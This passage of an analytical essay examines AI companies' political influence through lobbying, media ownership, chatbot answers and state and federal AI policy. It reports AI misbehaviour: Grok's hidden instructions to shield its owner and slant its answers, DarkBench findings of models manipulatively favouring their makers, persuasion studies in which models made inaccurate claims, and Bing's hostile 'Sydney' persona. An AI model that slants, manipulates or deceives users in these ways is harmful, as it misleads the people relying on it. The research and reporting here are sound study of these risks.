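The government can also delay a product's release. In June 2026 it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of cybersecurity concerns. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that the administration demanded limits on access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, and later lifted those limits. It also cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. A delay can be expensive for a developer when its rivals release new models every few months.

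Investigations are slower but can cover the whole industry. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents, so an investigation might make the government less dependent on what companies choose to publish. An investigation could also end without any penalty or new rule.

### A weaker state or a partner?

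A government can punish one company fairly easily if others sell something similar. The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI also supplied it with AI models. Excluding all four companies would have been much harder. The dispute is therefore better evidence of the limits of Anthropic's structural power than of the industry's, and Lindblom was writing about business as a whole. Restrictions that hit every leading developer would be a better test. The June limits fell mainly on one company and didn't last. The government may have lifted them because the danger had passed, or because keeping them would have done too much harm.

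In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classifies the companies' influence as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. A new government can stop listening to lobbyists on its first day, but replacing the software in every hospital and tax office takes longer.

Barnett's proposed restraints would ban the training of larger models but let people keep using existing ones that are safe. Hospitals and tax offices could carry on as before, but investors could not, because much of the money going into data centres depends on AI continuing to improve. A government that wants to stop more powerful models may therefore find dependence on AI investment a bigger obstacle than dependence on AI services.

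The state may also prefer working with AI companies to fighting them. Kak told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much for a favourable industrial policy as to deter regulation. The companies would get contracts and support, and the government would get growth and military technology. Kommersant also reported talk of the government taking stakes in leading AI companies. This could give the public a share of the profits, but it would also give the government a reason to protect those profits. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 5% would reduce the value of the public's stake by $5 billion.

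A partnership of this kind could make both sides harder for anyone else to control, without weakening the state. Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use AI to watch Americans, and a company more dependent on government contracts might have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. But voters did not choose Anthropic's managers to set limits on the armed forces. Congress could have written rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, instead of leaving a company and a government department to negotiate them in a contract.

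## Shaping public opinion through media and AI models

A company that wants more favorable laws can also try to change what voters think. It can own or pay for the media they read and watch, or shape the answers its AI models give them. Rich owners have used newspapers and television to influence voters for more than a century, and economists have measured some of the effects. Influence through AI models is newer, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments in which researchers, rather than companies, told the model what to argue.

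### Who owns and pays for the media

Several makers of leading AI models also run platforms where people get their news. Google owns YouTube and the most widely used search engine, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, roughly 375 times what the two AI networks are known to have spent on the 2026 elections. He renamed it X, and in 2025 he merged it with his AI company, xAI. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, owns 15% of the joint venture that has run TikTok in the United States since January 2026.

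Smaller outlets cost far less. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, and promised its hosts editorial independence. An owner who goes against the audience's views can lose the audience that made the outlet useful to own. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned *The Washington Post* since 2013. When the newspaper dropped a planned endorsement of Kamala Harris in October 2024, more than 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions within days.

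AI companies also pay publishers for the right to use their articles. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. A publisher that receives $50 million a year from one company has a reason not to annoy it. But the *Journal* has since published damaging stories about OpenAI, including a late 2026 report that the company's revenue had stalled.

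The industry's critics fund journalism too. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder concerned about the dangers of AI, helps pay for fellowships that place young reporters at leading news organisations. The centre that runs the fellowships describes its work openly, so readers can at least find out about them.

Other payments are harder to see. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, paid for a campaign that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the same network to anonymous accounts on X. One account mocked people who fear AI, while another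 pretended to be one of them and posted violent jokes. Both began posting about AI on the same day.

### An AI-written news site

Barnett cites what he calls a documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. AI did write nearly all of the site, but the evidence that an AI company paid for it is weak.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen at The Wire by Acutus. Chen would only do a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, and Johnston could find no trace of Chen. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes running all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.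 Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also included a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Acutus published 42 articles that the site's own automated review had marked as needing revision.

Acutus is connected to OpenAI through several organisations. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus, promoted Acutus articles on X and appeared in one as an expert. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped to fund. Johnston concluded from these links that OpenAI itself appeared to be funding the site through super PACs and public relations firms, though he said he might be wrong. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* described the links as "not a smoking gun".

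Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story, saying that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. OpenAI denied funding Leading the Future or Build American AI, although Obsolete reports that the nonprofit's director had called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist. It is fair to conclude that a contractor for the network used an AI-written news site, but there is no public proof that OpenAI paid for it or that the network's leaders knew about it.

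Barnett also exaggerates by describing the site as focused on critics of AI. Only 14 of its 94 articles (about 15%) were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry and Republican candidates for the Senate. That mix looks more like the work of a public relations firm with a range of clients.

Acutus probably changed very few minds. Johnston found just four posts on X that linked to it, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that it had almost no traffic and published nothing new after he exposed it.

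Political sites disguised as news outlets are also a common campaign tactic, with or without AI. A nonprofit connected to a conservative donor club in California spent more than $63,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for several such sites before the 2024 election, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy’s Amy Acton ad tied to California* (2026). The advertisements appeared on people's screens up to 18 million times, at about a third of a cent each, though many people must have scrolled past them.

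### What media owners have achieved

People choose their news partly to suit their opinions, so the fact that Fox News viewers vote Republican doesn't show that the channel persuaded them. To measure a channel's influence, economists have looked for places that received it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to politics.

Fox News, the conservative channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in 1996, reached American towns at different times because local cable companies decided when to carry it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared voting in more than 9,000 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in those without. This implies that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of the viewers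 who would not otherwise have voted Republican, depending on how many people count as viewers.

In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected voting. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies did not seem to choose the numbers to suit local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week on average, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Most households may have watched no more than before, while a few watched for hours. According to the study's model of how viewers choose channels and change their minds, the Republican share without Fox News would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate depends on many more assumptions, though the channel did have a much larger audience by then.

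Entertainment can have political effects too. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s and broadcast no national news until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that received its signal before 1985 with those that received it later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was almost one percentage point higher in places with early access, and a difference persisted through five elections. The effect was strongest among people who had been small children or middle-aged when the channels arrived. The children grew up with weaker cognitive skills and less interest in civic life, while the older viewers kept watching the channels, including the news they later broadcast.

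The owner of a social platform has a different kind of control, because they can change the order of posts without writing any of them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. They also took a less favourable view of Ukraine's president, but their party loyalty did not change.

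Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in political attitudes. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave users a chronological feed for three months, but this only tested the effect of removing an algorithmic feed from people who had used one for years.

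Gauthier and colleagues did not show that Musk designed the feed to favour conservatives. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could have the same result. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed that someone could easily use a feed to shift political attitudes on purpose. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer hostile political posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect.

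All these effects would be large enough to decide a close election, but they are effects on people's views of parties and politicians. Moving voters to the right would not necessarily help an AI company get the particular rules it wants, because both American parties include people who want to regulate AI. The company might gain more from a feed that showed fewer stories about data centres and electricity bills, but none of these studies tested anything like that.

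### How a maker's choices enter an answer

A newspaper's owner can tell an editor what to print. The maker of an AI model has less direct control over any single answer, but can influence all of the model's answers at once, at several stages.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of web pages, books and code. They decide which sites to include and how often to train on each one. If the collection contains a hundred articles about the drawbacks of regulating AI for every article about the benefits, the model will probably describe the drawbacks more readily.

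Developers next train the model on feedback. People, or other AI models following written guidelines, compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This can introduce an unplanned slant. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people than models without such training did.

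Before each conversation, the company also adds instructions that users normally don't see. An employee can rewrite these in minutes, whereas training a new model takes months.

Finally, many chatbots search the web before answering, so the companies that run them have to decide which sites to trust. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) illustrates why this choice matters. Shortly before the midterm elections, reporters examined 37 websites that mostly promoted Democrats, ten of which posed as local newspapers. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. Someone had registered all but one of the sites within eight minutes of each other, but nobody could establish who.

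NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 37 questions about the candidates. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers and Gemini in none, although Gemini refused to answer seven questions. The reporters asked each question only once, and answers to the same question can vary, so the exact counts are unreliable, but a gap of 19 to 0 is unlikely to be luck. ChatGPT also cited one of the sites every time they asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, probably because there was so little real news about them.

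There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to help these candidates. Whoever built the sites designed them for chatbots, with articles written as questions and answers and a plain-text file listing every article for AI systems. Acutus also had such a file. A site with hardly any human readers can still reach voters if a popular chatbot repeats its claims, which depends on how carefully the chatbot's maker chooses sources.

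### Do models favour their makers?

The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had a hidden instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI manager blamed an employee who had made the change without permission, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. The company again blamed an unauthorised change and started to publish Grok's instructions.

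In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and blamed new instructions. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI then instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead of Musk's stated views.

Musk also intervened openly. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation that July, he apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a subject he often raises. *The New York Times* put the same 41 political questions to successive versions and found that xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so even an owner who intervenes doesn't fully control the answers.

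In these cases, outsiders could trace a change in the answers to a change the company made, which is rarely possible. They know much less about other developers. In *DarkBench*, Esben Kran and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from five companies for manipulative behaviour and concluded that some companies had designed their models to favour their own products. This shows that a company's commercial interests can affect its models' answers, though recommending the company's own chatbot is very different from arguing against a law.

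Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked models from several countries to describe thousands of public figures. How favourable the descriptions were depended partly on the model's country of origin. These differences could come from regulation or training data rather than the companies' own preferences. Chinese rules, for example, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

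The best way to test whether AI models favour their makers' interests would be to ask each company's model about an AI bill that the company supports and its rival opposes. Researchers could ask many times, in many wordings, and check whether the answers lean towards the company's position. Such a lean would not prove that the company intended it. Anthropic's models, for example, might give cautious answers about AI because the company trained them to be cautious about everything.

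### How well AI persuades people

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, provided early evidence that a slanted AI model can change what people think. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with an assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and in a survey straight afterwards their own opinions had moved the same way. Most did not notice the slant. Jakesch and colleagues used an old model, and they did not check whether the change lasted.

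In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

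The study also found that a model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points. Knowing personal details about the participant added less than half a point. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. A developer could therefore, even by accident, make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger.

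Other people could also use AI models to change opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

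*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included former world debating champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far people moved participants' opinions, and how much further AI moved them.

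| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters lost to the AI again after coaching in which they practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

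The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

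In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

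### From a paid experiment to public opinion

These experiments show what AI can do when someone instructs it to persuade a person who has agreed to listen. The conversations in the first experiment of 2026 lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing a policy with a chatbot unless someone paid them. If 5% of adults each had one such conversation, average agreement across all adults would rise by about 0.65 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. A company could have a larger effect by reaching people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows how far the effects of many conversations add up.

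Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies that people have hardly considered. In an experiment before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris, and likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opinions about rules for AI developers are probably easier to change, because few people have firm views on safety reports or federal pre-emption. Opposition to data centres is probably harder to change, since opponents can point to their own electricity bills.

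A chatbot may also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with models that favoured Joe Biden, though the models' makers had presumably not set out to help him. Biden's lead over Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The experiment suggests that a model's existing slant can affect users, but these voters discussed the election because researchers asked them to.

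To show that a company is steering opinion on AI policy, researchers would need to find a slant that serves the company, trace it to the company's choices, and measure its effect on people in ordinary use. The Grok cases provide good evidence for the second step, and the persuasion experiments make an effect in ordinary use plausible. None of the studies described here completes all three steps for a law that an AI company cares about.

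Competition limits how much one AI company can sway opinion through its chatbot. A person who doubts Grok's answer can ask ChatGPT or Claude, and journalists can compare them, as NPR did. But most people won't ask three chatbots the same question, especially if the first answer seems reasonable. Competition also doesn't correct a slant that all the companies share. They might disagree about safety reports but all prefer a model that sounds optimistic about AI.

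Access to persuasive AI may matter less than access to an audience. The 2025 experiments suggest that a charity or campaign group could use a small open-weight model to argue its case, but it would still have to find people willing to talk to the model. OpenAI already has more than a billion users a week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could flow to AI suppliers even if everyone had equal access, because the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

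Distrust of AI protects people from its influence mainly by keeping them from using it. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Once people are reading an AI's arguments, knowing the source seems to make little difference, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Many Americans already distrust the AI industry, and might object strongly if they caught a chatbot defending its maker. The company would then lose more support than it had gained from the chatbot's slant.

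People noticed the changes to Grok because they were crude and many of its replies were public. A subtler slant, such as consistently mentioning a law's drawbacks before its benefits, would be much harder to detect. Everyone who watches a television advertisement sees the same thing, but chatbot conversations are private and no two are alike. Outsiders can ask a model thousands of test questions, but they can't see its replies to real users. The companies can see those replies, which gives them a way to measure their influence that independent researchers lack.

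### When AI makes and selects the culture

The danger described so far is that people who own AI use it to influence others. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about a slower change that could happen without any owner planning it. They treat culture as something that evolves, in which stories, beliefs and customs compete and the ones people pass on survive.

Until now, every piece of culture has depended on people to sustain and spread it. A useful idea, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, could spread because it helped the people who adopted it. A harmful idea could also spread, for example by exploiting people's fears. But if it did enough damage, the communities that held it declined or lost out to others, and the idea declined with them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an imperfect limit on how harmful a culture could become.

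AI could weaken people's influence over which ideas spread by taking over their role in creating and sharing them. AI systems already write articles, make pictures and recommend what to watch. If they also produced most new material, chose what to pass on and learned from one another's output, an idea could spread because machines copied it easily, whether or not it was good for anyone. Human writers might start to write for AI systems, as many now write headlines for search engines. Societies took decades to learn to be wary of spam and addictive social media. Change would be faster with AI, so they might have much less time to adapt.

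AI has already begun to affect the media and the way people speak. Plagiarism Today reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites by the summer of 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcasts and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. These words are harmless, but their spread shows that people pick up habits from a machine even when they are speaking without it.

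As long as people decide what to read and pay for, they will still do much of the selecting of which culture spreads, because an AI company that wants subscribers has to offer something they like. This is a good reason to doubt that culture will soon stop depending on people. It is a weaker reason to think the culture will be good for them, since people also like things that harm them, and AI could find those things faster than any editor.

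The old safeguard, the failure of harmful communities, may also have offered little protection. Foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years in China, and the communities that practised it did not die out. It ended within a few generations after reformers campaigned against it and parents stopped binding their daughters' feet. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that people can deliberately guide culture in this way, through education and criticism. If argument has protected people more than the failure of harmful communities has, the most important question is whether people can still hear and trust one another when AI systems carry most of the conversation.

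The makers of AI might not control the result either. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Microsoft had not intended this and soon restricted the chatbot, but users had already posted their conversations online and newspapers had written about them. Developers then trained later models on text that included these accounts. Kulveit and colleagues note that other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting, and that developers usually adjust their products to prevent it.

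## What AI companies have gained and lost in policy

Influence over officials and voters turns back into economic power only if the resulting rules raise or protect a company's income. AI companies have gained tax breaks and postponements worth billions of dollars. Since 2025, much of the industry has also wanted a federal law overriding state AI rules, but it has not gotten one. Even where companies got what they wanted, it is often doubtful that their influence was the reason.

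### How to judge whether influence worked

Suppose a company asks a governor to cut a bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and she signs a version with the lower figure. This alone is weak evidence that the company caused the change, because she may have wanted a lower fine anyway. The evidence is stronger if she defended the higher figure until the company's lobbyists visited her office, and drafts of the bill show that the fine fell just afterward. It is weaker if a neighboring state where nobody lobbied also chose $1 million.

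It is easy to find a request that matches a policy when many people have made requests. The Trump administration received 8,755 comments on its AI plan in early 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Almost any decision would have pleased at least one commenter.

Even without lobbying, politicians could want a single set of AI rules for the same reasons Congress has overridden state laws on earlier technologies. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how Congress treated technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food. When Congress overrode state laws, it generally wanted to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to prevent a few states from imposing their preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise.

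### The attempt to override state laws

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules on the security of advanced AI if they voluntarily let the federal government examine their models (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, described the incentive as "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google's submission largely echoed OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz had already warned in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that a patchwork of state laws on AI development would get in the way of a national strategy.

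Republicans in the House of Representatives then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. Still, companies with enormous budgets had failed to hold together a majority of the party most sympathetic to them. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt that November, which also failed.

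President Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, the same fund the Senate version of the moratorium had relied on. The order can't override state laws itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its own request that doing so would take an act of Congress.

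In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, for an act that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children. Andreessen Horowitz proposed much the same division in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, with Congress regulating how companies develop models and states punishing harmful uses. Both justify the division by pointing out that AI development crosses state lines.

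This is the closest match between a request and a policy in the dispute, but it isn't exact. In its roadmap, Andreessen Horowitz asked for a national standard for what developers disclose about their models, which the White House left out. The White House also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, which isn't in the roadmap.

The two may have agreed before anyone lobbied. The executive order gave the president's special adviser for AI and crypto a role in most of its steps. The adviser at the time was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who already knew what investors think of state regulation. Any influence the industry had here may have come through his appointment.

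### What happened in the states

The administration's pressure had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have hastened its replacement.

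The evidence is clearer in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. The timing and the letter are good evidence that the White House stopped it, but they don't show how far any company had shaped the White House's view.

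Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, even though CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025.

### Where pre-emption stands after the election

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers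 on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

The election moved the bill further from what the industry wanted. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they had hoped to avoid. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change.

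Neither side can easily settle the dispute. *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, notes that Democrats lack both the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The executive order remains in force, and so do the state laws until a court strikes them down. After two years of trying, the companies have not obtained a federal law, though the federal government will sue states on their behalf.

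### California's veto and New York's rewrite

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

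Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to developers of very large models. SB 53 requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it drops the vetoed bill's requirement that they be able to shut models down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. It differs from the vetoed bill mostly in the parts that companies had disliked.

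Newsom began his message vetoing SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which fits the idea of structural power. But besides AI companies, Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress, and some prominent academics who feared for open research wanted him to veto the bill. After the veto, he commissioned an expert report, and SB 53 followed much of its advice. The companies probably contributed to the veto, but nobody can say whether he would have signed the bill without their opposition.

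New York is a better comparison because the drafts are public. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it that December after the legislature agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $3 million for later violations and $1 million for a first, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

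Hochul took much of the new wording from California's law, so the changes reflect what companies had already accepted there. But developers in New York must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. The AI industry's main super PAC began its campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when the negotiation was nearly over, so the campaign can't explain much of the outcome.

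### Europe's delay and its new powers

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU then adopted amendments called the Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI built into products, a delay of 12 months.

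The companies got most of the time they asked for, but some delay was likely even without a campaign. The bodies writing the EU's technical standards were badly behind schedule, and companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly how. Most of the companies that benefit do not make the leading models, and a bank or a recruitment firm gains at least as much from the delay as OpenAI does.

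The makers of leading models suffered a policy loss on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the most serious risks. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, the maximum based on 2025 revenue is about $138 million. It would rise to about $2 billion after a full year at the company's recent annual revenue rate of $68 billion. These fines are a much more serious threat than those in New York or California, if the Commission is willing to impose them on American companies over their government's objections.

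### Tax, electricity, chips and copyright

The most valuable gain may be a tax change that most accounts of AI policy leave out. The budget law from which the Senate removed the moratorium lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. Under the previous law, a company buying servers in 2026 could have deducted 20% immediately and spread the rest over six tax years. The table shows the deductions for $100 billion of servers, in billions of dollars.

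| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous law | 36.0 | 25.6 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| New law | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The federal tax rate on profits is 21%, so the new law cuts the first year's tax by $21 billion instead of $7.6 billion. The company keeps an extra $13.4 billion that year. It pays the money back through higher taxes later, so the tax cut works like an interest-free loan. If the company would otherwise have paid 7% interest, the benefit is worth about $1.9 billion.

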